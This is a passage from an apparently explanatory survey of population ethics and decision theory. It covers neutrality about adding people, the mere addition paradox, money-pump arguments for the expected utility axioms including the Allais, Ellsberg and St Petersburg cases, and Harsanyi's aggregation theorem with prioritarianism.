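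Rabinowicz's account makes greediness look less mysterious. One reasonable person might value the woman's 70 years enough to prefer Outcome 3, and another might not, while both count the man's loss as a loss. But the account doesn't let us ignore population effects when judging road safety or the climate, which is what made the intuition useful. If reasonable people may weigh the extra lives differently, we have to check whether their weights change the answer.

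A defender of gaps also needs greediness to answer an argument by Tomi Francis, which Thornley reports:

| | 100 existing people | 10 billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Never exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, because it is better for everyone who already exists and the extra people are happy. C seems better than B, because a hundred people each lose one unit while ten billion each gain 59. By transitivity, C is better than A, even though it differs from A only by adding ten billion happy people. Someone who believes in gaps can deny that B is better than A, but only by saying that the neutral additions cancel out the benefit to the hundred.

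### Permissions that depend on the options

Broome leaves open another way to save the intuition. Even if a couple would make the world better by having a child, they might do nothing wrong by not having one. Neutrality would then be about what we may do rather than which outcome is better.

Whether an act is permissible often depends on the alternatives. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius 2022) discusses an example from Derek Parfit. If a woman can either have a child with a mild disability or have no child, both choices seem permissible. But if she could also have the same child without the disability, it would be wrong to have the child with it. Similarly, the planner may create a slightly happy Alice when the only alternative is not creating her, but perhaps not when the planner could make Alice very happy for a dollar. If the planner judges each offer by all the options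 that were available at the start, she can refuse every offer and keep her 98 cents, but she then has to reject decision-tree separability.

Thornley argues that views about permission face a dilemma of their own. Suppose we must create either Amy, with a barely good life at level 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at level 100. A *narrow* person-affecting view lets us create either, while a *wide* view requires us to create Bobby.

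Now add the option of creating both children at level 10. Someone with a narrow view has to accept at least one of three awkward answers:

- We may still create Amy alone at level 1. But creating both children would be better for her, would add another good life, and would leave everyone equal.
- We may create both. But this is much worse for Bobby than level 100, and all we get in return is a mediocre life for Amy.
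- We may create only Bobby, at level 100. Then adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares the last answer to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when offered apple or blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter said there was also cherry. Still, this is probably the best answer for a narrow view, because the new option explains the change. Amy could now have had level 10, so she has a complaint about level 1 that she didn't have before.

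People with wide views can say that we must create Bobby in both cases. But their views run into trouble when the choices come one at a time. Suppose that pulling a left lever creates Amy, and pulling a right lever later prevents Bobby from existing. Taken separately, each pull is permissible, since we may create Amy rather than nobody and needn't create Bobby. But if someone ties the levers together, so that we can only pull both or neither, we are choosing between Amy and Bobby, and pulling both is wrong. It is odd that tying the levers together should change whether we may pull both.

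The alternative is to say that pulling both is wrong even when they are pulled one at a time. In that case, a friend who asks whether to have a child must also tell us about the children they had, or decided not to have, decades ago. If an earlier child had a worse life than the new one would have, the friend is obliged to have the new one.

This repeats the disagreement about the professor's plan. Anyone who accepts decision-tree separability will let the string matter, while those who reject it can let the past matter. But the friend's obligation is harder to accept than the professor's restraint, because the professor at least chose his plan.

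### Infinite chains of lives

Kowalczyk (2021), in *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, argues against neutrality with an endless series of options. In the example, a man called Zeno could be added to the world. His life would be good at every moment, so it would be better the longer it lasted. He could live for 80 years, or 40, or 20, and so on, with no effect on anyone else. Each outcome is better than the next, and the series approaches an outcome in which Zeno never exists.

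Ordinary transitivity lets us compare the first and last outcomes in any finite chain. Kowalczyk extends it to infinite chains, so that if each outcome is better than the next and the series converges on a limit, the first outcome is better than the limit. Adding Zeno for 80 years is therefore better than not adding him. By the same reasoning, adding a life that is bad at every moment makes things worse, and adding one that is neutral at every moment makes no difference.

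The argument assumes that a life can be as short as we like. If a life must last at least a day, the series ends with a one-day life, and we can't conclude anything from it about nonexistence. Kowalczyk notes that the argument still works if a life must last *longer* than a day, because the limit of exactly one day isn't then a life. A defender of neutrality can also deny that a very short life is close to no life at all, since only the short life involves somebody whose interests count. Kowalczyk thinks it implausible to treat the number of people as a separate kind of distance, but anyone drawn to a person-affecting view may find it natural.

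Kowalczyk also constructs a money pump. Suppose someone thinks it better to add Zeno with a miserable life than not to add him. An average utilitarian, who ranks populations by their average wellbeing, could think so if everyone else were even more miserable. This person can choose for free between not adding Zeno and adding him with 80 years of misery, or 40, or 20, and so on. Whatever they choose, they may then switch to the next-better outcome for a small fee. They will pay to halve Zeno's miserable life if they added him, or to add him if they didn't. Either way, they pay for something they could have had for free.

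Menus with infinitely many options can cause trouble for anyone. For example, someone who may ask for any whole number of dollars could always have asked for more. Kowalczyk therefore uses only compact menus, which roughly means that the options stay within finite bounds and that whenever they close in on a limit, the limit is also on the menu. It is reasonable to expect a moral view to permit some choice from such a menu.

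The pump doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose someone thinks it worse to add Zeno with a good life than not to add him. They prefer no Zeno to Zeno living 80 good years, 80 years to 40, 40 to 20, and so on. Since they rank no Zeno above every other option, they can choose it and turn down every later offer. The same contrast holds for permissions. A person who thinks they may create miserable people might end up paying for nothing, while a person who thinks they needn't create happy people can avoid this.

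Kowalczyk concludes that, other things equal, there is more reason not to create bad lives than to create good ones. This supports only a weak asymmetry, because Kowalczyk still holds that adding good lives makes the world better. The conclusion also assumes that no other money pump exploits people who decline to create good lives, which Kowalczyk believes but doesn't prove.

### The mere addition paradox

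Parfit's *mere addition paradox* tests whether common judgements about populations fit together at all. Arrhenius uses a version that we can illustrate with three populations:

| Population | Number of people and welfare |
|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 at level 100 |
| Mixed | 1,000 at level 101 and 999,000 at level 1 |
| Large | 1,000,000 at level 2 |

Mixed seems better than Small, because it has a thousand people who are even better off and many others whose lives are worth living. Large seems better than Mixed, because it has the same number of people, perfect equality, and average welfare of 2 rather than 1.1. But Small seems better than Large, where everyone's life is barely worth living. Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion* is the claim that for any very happy population, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

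These judgements form a circle, so someone who acted on all three would pay to keep Small in an upfront pump. A person who treats neutrality as a gap can avoid the circle by denying that Mixed is better than Small. But if lives at level 1 are neutral to add, Mixed isn't worse than Small either. Since Large is better than Mixed, Large can't be worse than Small, even if the original thousand people fall from level 100 to level 2. This is another example of greediness. A defender of neutrality could say that adding people at level 1 makes things worse, but then it would be bad to add some people whose lives are worth living.

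### Does it help to give up transitivity?

Temkin and Rachels might keep all three judgements by denying that betterness is transitive. Arrhenius shows that this isn't enough, because the judgements also violate the requirement he uses in place of transitivity, that in any set of populations at least one isn't worse than any other. They violate it directly, since Small is worse than Mixed, Mixed is worse than Large, and Large is worse than Small.

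If an action is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, then choosing any of the three options is wrong. The alternative view that no choice in such cases is right or wrong gives the wrong answer if we add a fourth option in which everyone has a dreadful life. Choosing that option would plainly be wrong, but the view implies that it wouldn't be.

Some philosophers hope to escape by talking only about what we ought to do, since permissions aren't transitive anyway. Arrhenius answers with a version of the paradox that never mentions better outcomes. Add a population called Larger Welfare, with a million people at level 3, and suppose that these four populations are the only options:

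1. Choosing Large is wrong, because everyone could be better off in an equal population of the same size.
2. If it is wrong to choose Large, it is wrong to choose Mixed, which has the same number of people, a lower average and less equality.
3. If it is wrong to choose Mixed, it is wrong to choose Small, which lacks the extra good lives and has a slightly less happy thousand.
4. If it is wrong to choose Small, with its very happy people, it is wrong to choose Larger Welfare, where lives are barely worth living.

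Every option is then wrong, although it should always be possible to avoid acting wrongly.

Someone with a person-affecting view has a good reason to reject step 3. Mixed may be wrong because the people at level 1 could have been better off, but nobody has that complaint about Small, where those people don't exist. Arrhenius agrees that this step is questionable, but says a similar result follows if we replace it with two conditions that are harder to deny. Roughly, there is some number of horrible lives it would be wrong to add if we could add people with good lives instead, and there is some very large benefit it would be wrong to withhold from a vast number of people to give one person a tiny benefit.

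### Does uncertainty help?

Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025), in *Population ethics under risk*, show that these conflicts persist when we rank only risky prospects, if we accept dominance across the ways things might turn out. This matters because real policies never guarantee a particular population. Suppose we get the population we choose if a coin lands heads, and some fixed population if it lands tails. The prospects differ only if the coin lands heads, so dominance ranks them in the same way as the populations, and the circle from Small to Mixed to Large reappears. The same method extends any impossibility theorem about guaranteed outcomes to risky prospects.

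Arrhenius and Stefánsson also derive a conflict without using dominance. It seems that we can always accept a slightly lower chance of a very happy population in exchange for enough barely happy people. But repeating this trade keeps lowering that chance, and it also seems that there must be a limit to how much of it we should give up.

Risk creates new problems for theories that work well when outcomes are certain. Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since a vast population at level 1 has a low average. But suppose an average utilitarian maximises expected value and there is no upper limit to how well a life can go. Rather than a population at level 100 for certain, they would choose a 99.9% chance of the vast population at level 1 and a 0.1% chance of a population at level 1,000,000, because the expected average of this gamble is about 1,001.

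## What do the arguments demand when outcomes are uncertain, and does utilitarianism pass?

According to money-pump arguments, someone who prefers one option to another should not reverse that preference when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both. Utilitarians who maximise expected total welfare meet this demand if every option has finitely many possible outcomes. But if there is no upper limit to how much welfare there could be, some gambles are better than anything they could lead to, and an exploiter can use this to make a utilitarian pay. People who refuse to accept any chance of a grave wrong are harder to exploit than one might expect.

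### Four hundred lives for certain

In *Feeling Moral*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether we should save 400 people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. He says most people choose the first option, which he thinks is foolish because the gamble saves 450 people on average.

Expected utility theory by itself doesn't support Yudkowsky. Suppose a rescuer thinks that saving 500 people is only 5% better than saving 400, perhaps because 400 are enough to keep a small nation alive. A 90% chance of saving 500 is then worth less to her than saving 400 for certain, so she should take the certain option. Yudkowsky rules this out by assuming that each further life saved is worth as much as the one before. That is a claim about the value of lives, and someone can reject it without being incoherent.

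Now suppose the rescue can go ahead only if a storm clears, which has a 10% chance of happening. The safe plan then has a 10% chance of saving 400 people, and the risky plan has a 9% chance of saving 500. Someone who preferred the certain rescue might now choose the risky plan, since both will probably fail and a 9% chance is nearly as good as 10%.

No values for the lives saved can explain both choices. Let u(400) and u(500) be the values of saving 400 and 500 people, with saving nobody valued at zero. The first choice requires u(400) to be greater than 0.9 × u(500). The second requires 0.1 × u(400) to be less than 0.09 × u(500), so u(400) must be less than 0.9 × u(500), which contradicts the first. The rescuer violated independence because she reversed her preference when both plans gained the same 90% chance of saving nobody.

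### Paying to keep a plan

The rescuer has already arranged the risky plan. Before anyone knows whether the storm will clear, a contractor makes her an offer:

| The contractor offers | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Now: to leave the risky plan alone for $1,000 | She keeps the risky plan and is $1,000 poorer | They wait for the weather |
| If the storm clears: to switch to the safe plan for free | She saves 400 people for certain | She has a 90% chance of saving 500 |

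She reasons backwards:

1. If the storm cleared, she would prefer to save 400 people for certain, so she would switch.
2. Refusing the first offer therefore gives her a 10% chance of saving 400.
3. Paying gives her a 9% chance of saving 500, minus $1,000. She prefers this, provided the fee is small enough.

So she pays to keep a plan she could have kept for free by refusing both offers. Whatever the weather, she is $1,000 worse off than if she had refused both and the rescue had gone the same way.

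Gustafsson calls this the Independence Money Pump. It requires only the same limited self-trust as the Upfront Money Pump. It doesn't assume completeness or transitivity either, so a person who defends preferential gaps or circular betterness still has to answer it.

Expected utility theory needs a stronger version of independence, and the argument for that version does use both completeness and transitivity. Suppose the rescuer prefers saving 400 people for certain to the gamble, but is indifferent between the two plans before the storm clears. She hasn't reversed a preference, so the contractor can't exploit her. But she probably also prefers saving 399 people for certain to the gamble. Before the storm clears, a 10% chance of saving 400 is better than a 10% chance of saving 399. Since she is indifferent between a 10% chance of saving 400 and a 9% chance of saving 500, transitivity requires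 her to prefer the 9% chance of saving 500 to a 10% chance of saving 399. She then prefers the gamble to the safe plan for 399 before the storm clears and the reverse afterward, which the contractor can exploit. The argument needs completeness to rule out a gap, in which she neither prefers one of the original two plans nor is indifferent between them.

The online post *Money pumping* distinguishes two kinds of exploitation. Someone with cyclic preferences can return to where they started, so an exploiter can repeat the trades until they run out of money. Someone who violates independence can lose only once per lottery, because part of the lottery has to be settled along the way. The post adds that looking ahead and adjusting their choices may protect such a person from simple trades. But the rescuer pays *because* she looks ahead, and Gustafsson's argument needs only a single loss.

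### Allais and the price of certainty

The economist Maurice Allais published the most famous objection to independence in 1953. In the usual version, people choose between Lotteries 1 and 2, and then between Lotteries 3 and 4:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
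| Lottery 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2, because Lottery 1 is sure to make them rich. They also prefer Lottery 4 to Lottery 3, because they will probably get nothing either way. But within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, and if we ignore it, the second choice is identical to the first.

Gustafsson exploits these preferences with a coin toss. A gambler has a ticket that gives her Lottery 3 if the coin lands heads and Lottery 2 if it lands tails. A dealer offers to let her keep the ticket, with no further dealings, for $1. If she refuses, he will wait for the toss and then offer, for $2, to exchange Lottery 3 for Lottery 4, or Lottery 2 for Lottery 1. She would accept either exchange.

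Refusing the first offer therefore gets her Lottery 4 on heads and Lottery 1 on tails, minus $2. Together, these give her the same chances as her original ticket: a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. So she pays $1 for these chances to avoid paying $2, although she could have had them for free by turning down both offers.

The only assumption at the first offer is that the agent prefers a smaller fee to a larger one when the chances are otherwise the same. Gustafsson stresses that cautious people can accept this, because the larger fee leaves her poorer without reducing her risk.

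### Betting on unknown odds

A patient with a fatal illness can choose between three treatments. The first has worked in half of all similar cases. Exactly one of the other two would cure this patient, but nobody knows how likely each is to be the one that works. Elga and Gustafsson call someone who prefers the first treatment to each of the others *ambiguity-averse*. The preference is easy to understand, although the patient could also get an exactly even chance of a cure by tossing a coin to choose between the other two.

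Daniel Ellsberg used a similar preference to challenge independence. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If they can win $100 by betting on the color of a ball drawn from the urn, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, apparently because they want to know their chances, which are one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow.

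Elga and Gustafsson's money pump is easiest to follow with another of Ellsberg's examples, which has two urns. Half the balls in the known urn are red and half are black. The unknown urn also holds red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. An ambiguity-averse woman prefers a $100 bet on the known urn to the same bet on the unknown urn, whether the bet is on red or black.

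Now suppose she learns whether the two balls match in colour, but not what colour either is.

- If they match, the two bets on red will win or lose together, so she has no reason to prefer one to the other.
- If they don't match, a bet on red from one urn wins exactly when a bet on black from the other does. She might now like red from the unknown urn at least as much as red from the known urn. If she doesn't, she must prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known urn, because these are the same two bets under different names.

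So there is a colour for which she will like the unknown urn at least as much as the known one *whatever she learns*, even though she now prefers the known urn. Suppose the colour is red, and she holds a ticket for red from the known urn that carries a $1 charge. If she pays a dealer another dollar, he will do nothing. If she refuses, he will tell her whether the balls match and then let her exchange her ticket for one on the unknown urn with no charge. She would accept the exchange after either answer, to save the dollar. But for now she would rather have the known urn and pay $2 than have the unknown urn for free, so she pays the dealer to keep her ticket and avoid the information.

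Earlier arguments of this kind covered fewer people. Some applied only to people who choose naively, while others assumed a stronger form of backward induction or a particular set of axioms. Elga and Gustafsson don't need to say how people should represent unknown odds, and their pump also works on people who like unknown odds. The argument assumes that the woman has complete and transitive preferences, before and after she learns anything, and that she ignores possibilities her evidence has ruled out. It doesn't cover people with preferential gaps. It also doesn't cover people who consider ambiguity only to break exact ties, since they wouldn't pay to avoid it.

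### The case for caring about the whole gamble

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends people with Allais's preferences in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks a reasonable person can care about the average value of a gamble's results and also about features of the gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst result is. So it may be reasonable to give more weight to a 1% chance of winning nothing when that is the only thing that could go wrong than when there is already an 89% chance of winning nothing.

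Her theory starts with a gamble's worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, this weight is smaller than the chance itself. Suppose we use the square of the chance, and count nothing as 0, $1 million as 1 and $5 million as 2:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
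| Lottery 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Lottery 4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

Lottery 1 beats Lottery 2, and Lottery 4 beats Lottery 3, just as Allais's respondents thought.

Buchak rejects the *sure-thing principle*, the principle that we should ignore any circumstances in which two options have the same result. Someone who cares about a gamble as a whole can't ignore them, because they affect how bad the worst result is and how likely it is. But rejecting the principle doesn't stop the dealer with the coin. Buchak accepts that reducing every prize in a gamble while keeping the chances the same makes it worse, and this is all the dealer needs at the first offer. To keep her dollar, the gambler has to turn down the exchange after the toss, and Buchak appeals to resolute choice to explain how she can.

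This gives the gambler a better reason for keeping to her plan than the professor had. She adopted it because of the risks of the whole gamble, including branches that never came about, and these risks already mattered under her theory. But once the storm has cleared, a resolute rescuer has to take a 10% risk of saving nobody, although she would now rather save 400 people for certain. A rescuer with the same preferences who never had to wait for a storm would take the certain option. It is hard to see how the first rescuer could justify this difference to the 400 people, and anyone who accepts decision-tree separability will say that she can't.

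She could instead describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $1 million may be worse than winning nothing in a lottery that was always likely to lose, because it comes with regret. If she cares about the regret, the two are different outcomes and she hasn't violated independence. This seems reasonable for a gambler who has to live with the regret. It is less convincing for the rescuer, because her own regret seems too minor to decide whether hundreds of people live.

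### Duties that nothing can outweigh

Some people think certain wrongs are so grave that no benefit can justify any chance of committing them. Suppose a judge thinks this about convicting an innocent person. She is ready to convict a defendant based on a forensic test that leaves a one-in-a-billion chance that he is innocent. A supplier offers to remove this chance for $1 million of public money. She accepts, and would do so even if the chance were one in a trillion or smaller.

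The judge violates continuity. She prefers a correct conviction to the same conviction at a cost of $1 million, and she prefers either to convicting an innocent person. But she won't accept any chance of the wrongful conviction, however small, to save the money. So the supplier can charge her the same price however small the change in probability. Similarly, someone who thinks one good is infinitely better than all others will pay a fixed price to go from no chance of it to a minute chance.

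Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity only "almost a money-pump argument" because the judge gets something for her money. The rescuer who paid the contractor was worse off than she might have been, however things turned out, but the judge is better off in the one case in a trillion in which she would otherwise have convicted an innocent person. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle to conclude that the judge is irrational. This principle forbids paying a fixed amount for something as close as we like to what one could have had for free. He concedes that it may be less plausible than the ban on paying for nothing.

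He also concedes that an infinite difference in preference may justify her behaviour. If a wrongful conviction is infinitely worse than losing $1 million, then even a trillionth of that difference is worth more than $1 million. His argument is therefore compelling only against people who have no such infinite differences, or have them irrationally. It doesn't settle the dispute between the judge and her critics, who disagree about whether any wrong is infinitely worse than a loss of money.

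Gustafsson cites Kowalczyk for a rule that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. The rule compares prospects by their chance of the very worst outcome, then, if those are tied, by their chance of the next worst, and so on. No money pump can inflict a certain loss on someone who follows it, so an absolutist can be harder to exploit than someone with Allais's much more ordinary preferences.

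Almost every decision the judge makes carries some chance of a grave wrong, so if she never accepts that chance when she can avoid it, she will never convict anyone. If she instead ignores chances below 1%, she can convict in each of two separate trials with a 0.6% chance of a mistake. But if she has to decide both cases together, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1.2%, so she can't convict in both. Her verdicts then depend on whether she takes the trials separately or together, which has nothing to do with the defendants.

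### A gamble better than anything it can bring

Most utilitarians will accept a small chance of success if enough is at stake. *Expected Utility Maximization* compares a charity that is certain to save one patient with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people on average, so a utilitarian who maximises expected welfare supports it. This person satisfies all four axioms, because total welfare is the single numerical scale that expected utility theory requires, and none of the money pumps described so far works on them.

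But that is true only if each option has finitely many possible outcomes. There may be no upper limit to how much welfare the future could hold. Even if no single life can be better than a certain level, we can't be sure that there won't be one more person, or that the last person won't live for another second. We should then consider gambles with endlessly many possible results, like this version of the *St Petersburg game*, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads:

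| First heads on toss | Chance | Happy lives created |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 |
| ... | Halving each time | Doubling each time |

Each row adds one life to the expected total, since half of two is one, a quarter of four is one, and so on. The rows never end, so the expected total is infinite, although the game always produces a finite number of lives.

The game is therefore better than any result it could have, and we can show this without using infinite values. To show that it is better than creating eight lives for certain, we can use a shortened game that stops after eight tosses and creates 256 lives if none of them lands heads. The eight rows contribute one life each, and the 1/256 chance of no heads contributes one more, so the shortened game is worth nine lives. The full game is never worse than the shortened one and is sometimes better, so it too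 is better than eight lives for certain. If we stop later, the same reasoning shows that the game is better than 1,024 lives for certain, or any other number it could produce.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs built a money pump on this fact. Suppose a utilitarian planner already has the game as her prospect for the future. A forecaster who knows how it will turn out makes her an offer:

1. For the price of one happy life, the forecaster will go away and say nothing.
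2. If the planner refuses, the forecaster will tell her how many lives the game will produce. She may then exchange this result for a new game with the same chances, for the price of two lives.

Whatever number she hears, the planner will want to exchange it, because a new game minus two lives is still better than any finite number. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with her current chances minus two lives, whereas accepting it leaves her with those chances minus one life. She therefore gives up one life to avoid hearing the number, although she could have heard it, refused the exchange and kept her original prospect without giving up any lives.

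This is the same scheme as the contractor's, except that there are infinitely many possible announcements instead of a storm that either clears or doesn't. The planner can't easily dismiss such games as far-fetched. If she assigns even a one-in-a-trillion chance to a future of this kind, her own prospects also have infinite expected value, because a trillionth of an infinite amount is still infinite.

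### Is infinity to blame?

Perhaps everyone is vulnerable to money pumps that involve infinities. Gustafsson considers an endless series of offers, each of which gives a man a little more money. He can stop whenever he likes and keep his winnings, but if he accepts every offer, he has to return everything and pay a fee. It seems that he should accept each offer, because he prefers more money to less. If he does, he will pay for what he could have kept for free, even though his preferences are faultless.

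Gustafsson replies that the agent can't be rationally required to accept all the offers. If he were, he could foresee that accepting the first offer would lead to paying the fee, so he ought to refuse it, which contradicts the supposition. A similar argument, with a slightly stronger rule of caution, shows that it isn't even permissible to accept every offer.

It is harder to say when he should stop. He can't have a general duty to avoid the series, because an exploiter could then ask for a payment at the start, slightly smaller than the final fee, and he would pay it. He might plan to stop after a million offers, but when he got there he would have no more reason to stop than at any earlier point. He could refuse each offer at random with some small probability, which would be certain to stop him eventually unless he ignored the result and tried again. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that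 he should refuse to pay anything at the start and then walk away with what he already has.

That means turning down free money, but the man forgoes some gain whatever he does, since he could always have stopped one offer later. If forgoing a certain gain were enough to show irrationality, the argument would imply that everybody who prefers more money to less is irrational. Gustafsson therefore counts only exploitation, in which someone pays for what they could have kept. The man can always avoid a loss but can never avoid forgoing a gain, which is a reason, however arbitrary it may seem, to treat a dollar lost so differently from a million dollars refused.

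This reply doesn't help the planner. The forecaster makes her at most two offers, so her problem isn't that she can't find a best stopping point. Only the list of possible results is endless. She sacrifices one life to get a prospect she already had.

### What a utilitarian could give up

A utilitarian could say that value has an upper limit. The value of a future might keep rising with total welfare, but ever more slowly, so that it never goes above 1. This utilitarian ranks all certain outcomes as before. The St Petersburg game now has a finite value, so the planner would keep a sufficiently good result, and the forecaster can't rely on her to exchange it.

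The drawback is that she becomes timid when things are going well. Suppose she can have a future worth 0.999 for certain, or take a 99.8% chance of a better one and a 0.2% chance of a future worth nothing. Since no future can be worth more than 1, the gamble can't be worth more than 0.998, and she refuses it no matter how many extra happy lives it might bring. Her decisions can also depend on people she can't affect. If enough happy people lived in ancient Egypt, or live in distant galaxies, the total value is already close to the limit, and she should take fewer risks to help those alive now. Utilitarians usually hope to avoid such conclusions by giving each person's welfare the same weight.

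She could instead keep value unlimited and ignore very small chances. If she treats every result with a chance below one in a million as impossible, she counts only the first 19 rows of the game and values it at 19 lives. But any result has a tiny chance if we describe it precisely enough, so she needs a principled way to decide which results to group together. She will also see no reason to accept a free one-in-two-million chance of saving a stranger's life, although that chance plainly matters. She faces the judge's problem too. If each of a thousand rocket launches has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a bystander, she ignores the danger each time, although the launches together have about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing someone.

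Utilitarians' remaining option is to restrict the test to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which they pass. They can argue that the forecaster's scheme is hardly realistic, because there is no limit to how long it might take to work out or write down the number of lives, and by then many of those lives would be over and could not be exchanged for others. But in his argument for independence, Gustafsson rejects preferences that would lead to a loss in *any possible* situation, however unlikely. A utilitarian who rejects that standard can still hold that value is unlimited, but can no longer use the argument so freely against people with Allais's preferences, and would have to argue that exploitation matters only in situations we might really face. The rescuer's case would still count, since it requires only a storm and an unscrupulous contractor.

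## Can dominance arguments settle how to weigh one person's good against another's?

Dominance arguments can rule out some ways of combining people's interests, such as ranking outcomes by average welfare. But they can't settle how much a gain to one person counts against a loss to another unless we already have a way of comparing the two people's welfare and a commitment to treating them alike. They also rely on *ex ante Pareto*, the moral premise that one prospect is better than another if it is better in expectation for someone and worse in expectation for no one. Many egalitarians reject this premise.

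### Harsanyi's theorem

The classical utilitarians told us to add up everyone's welfare but hardly explained why we should add. The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply the missing argument. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a sum from conditions that don't mention adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them like this:

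- For each person, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for that person obeys expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking of prospects obeys it too.
- Ex ante Pareto holds.

It follows that we can represent the moral ranking by a weighted sum of people's utilities. An example with two people, Ann and Bob, is enough to show why. The pair (2, 0) stands for an outcome that gives Ann 2 units of utility and Bob none, and V is the moral value of an outcome, with V(0, 0) set at zero.

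1. A coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 0) gives Ann 1 unit on average and Bob nothing. For each of them it is exactly as good as (1, 0), so by ex ante Pareto it is morally as good. The moral value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' values, so V(1, 0) is half of V(2, 0).
2. In the same way, V(0, 1) is half of V(0, 2).
3. A coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each of them 1 unit on average, so it is as good as (1, 1). Therefore V(1, 1) is half of V(2, 0) plus half of V(0, 2).
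4. So V(1, 1) = V(1, 0) + V(0, 1).

The value of benefiting both Ann and Bob is the value of benefiting Ann plus the value of benefiting Bob. In general, the value V is *a* times Ann's utility plus *b* times Bob's, for some numbers *a* and *b*.

According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi used an indifference version of ex ante Pareto, on which prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good morally. Mongin (1994) states the theorem in this form. This version still yields the sum, but it allows *a* or *b* to be zero or negative, so we need the stronger principle to ensure that helping someone always counts in favour of an outcome.

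The result also has a counterpart for people with preferential gaps. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon represent each person by a set of utility functions and the moral ranking by a set of weighted sums. So giving up completeness doesn't by itself take us far from utilitarianism.

### Where the weights come from

Nothing so far makes *a* equal to *b*. The online post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* tries to show that (2, 0) must be as good as (1, 1), but this requires also assuming that it doesn't matter which of the two people gets the 2 units.

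Even that assumption makes sense only if we can compare Ann's units with Bob's. A utility function of this kind records how good various gambles are for one person, and its unit is arbitrary. If we measure Ann's utility in units half as large, all her numbers double and we must halve *a*. To say that Ann and Bob count equally, we need a way of comparing their gains and a commitment to impartiality. Neither follows from the theorem, and a person who gives Ann a hundred times Bob's weight satisfies all three of Harsanyi's conditions.

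The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised another doubt, which arises even for one person. Suppose Ann's well-being has a natural measure and her utility is its square root. Going from 0 to 100 then adds 10 units of utility, and going from 100 to 400 adds only another 10. Adding up such utilities favours people who are badly off, so it isn't utilitarianism as Bentham understood it. Greaves replies that there was probably no such natural measure. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was free to define them precisely in terms of utility, and the dispute is about the meaning of words. If she is right, whether someone counts as a utilitarian depends partly on how we choose to measure well-being.

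### Priority for the worse off

*Prioritarians* think a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Suppose they have a measure of well-being and add up the square roots of people's levels. A person at level 100 then contributes 10 to the total, a person at 196 contributes 14, and a person at 16 contributes 4.

When outcomes are uncertain, a prioritarian can take square roots before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. *Ex post* prioritarians take the root of each person's well-being in each final outcome and then average. If they can give Ann either level 100 for certain or a coin toss between 196 and 16, they choose 100, because its root is 10, while the roots of 196 and 16 average 9. But the toss gives Ann a higher expected level, 106, and affects nobody else, so choosing 100 violates ex ante Pareto. *Ex ante* prioritarians take the root of each person's expected well-being,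 so they choose the toss and seem to do better.

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that the problem returns when they make a choice after a coin has landed. Suppose these are the options:

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann 100, Bob 100 | Ann 196, Bob 16 |
| Tails | Ann 100, Bob 100 | Ann 16, Bob 196 |

1. If the coin lands heads, there is no risk left. The equal option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and the unequal one 14 + 4 = 18, so an ex ante prioritarian chooses the equal option.
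2. If it lands tails, the sums are the same, and so is the choice.
3. Before the toss, this plan gives each person an expectation of 100. The plan of choosing the unequal option both times would give each of them 106.

The ex ante prioritarian approves of every choice in a plan that is worse in expectation for everyone. This resembles a money pump, with expected well-being in place of money, although no one is exploiting the prioritarian.

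Like the professor, a prioritarian can escape by keeping to a plan. Before the toss, the unequal plan is worth about 20.6 (twice the square root of 106), so a resolute planner adopts it and sticks to it. Gustafsson objects that we have no good reason to calculate expectations from that moment. We could calculate them from the agent's first choice, but the problem returns if Ann decides after heads and Bob after tails, because each may be making a first choice. We could calculate them from the beginning of time, but it is doubtful that people who might never have existed had any definite expectation then. He also points out that once the coin has landed heads, the resolute planner knowingly raises Ann from 100 to 196 by letting Bob fall to 16. It is hard to see how this gives priority to the worse off.

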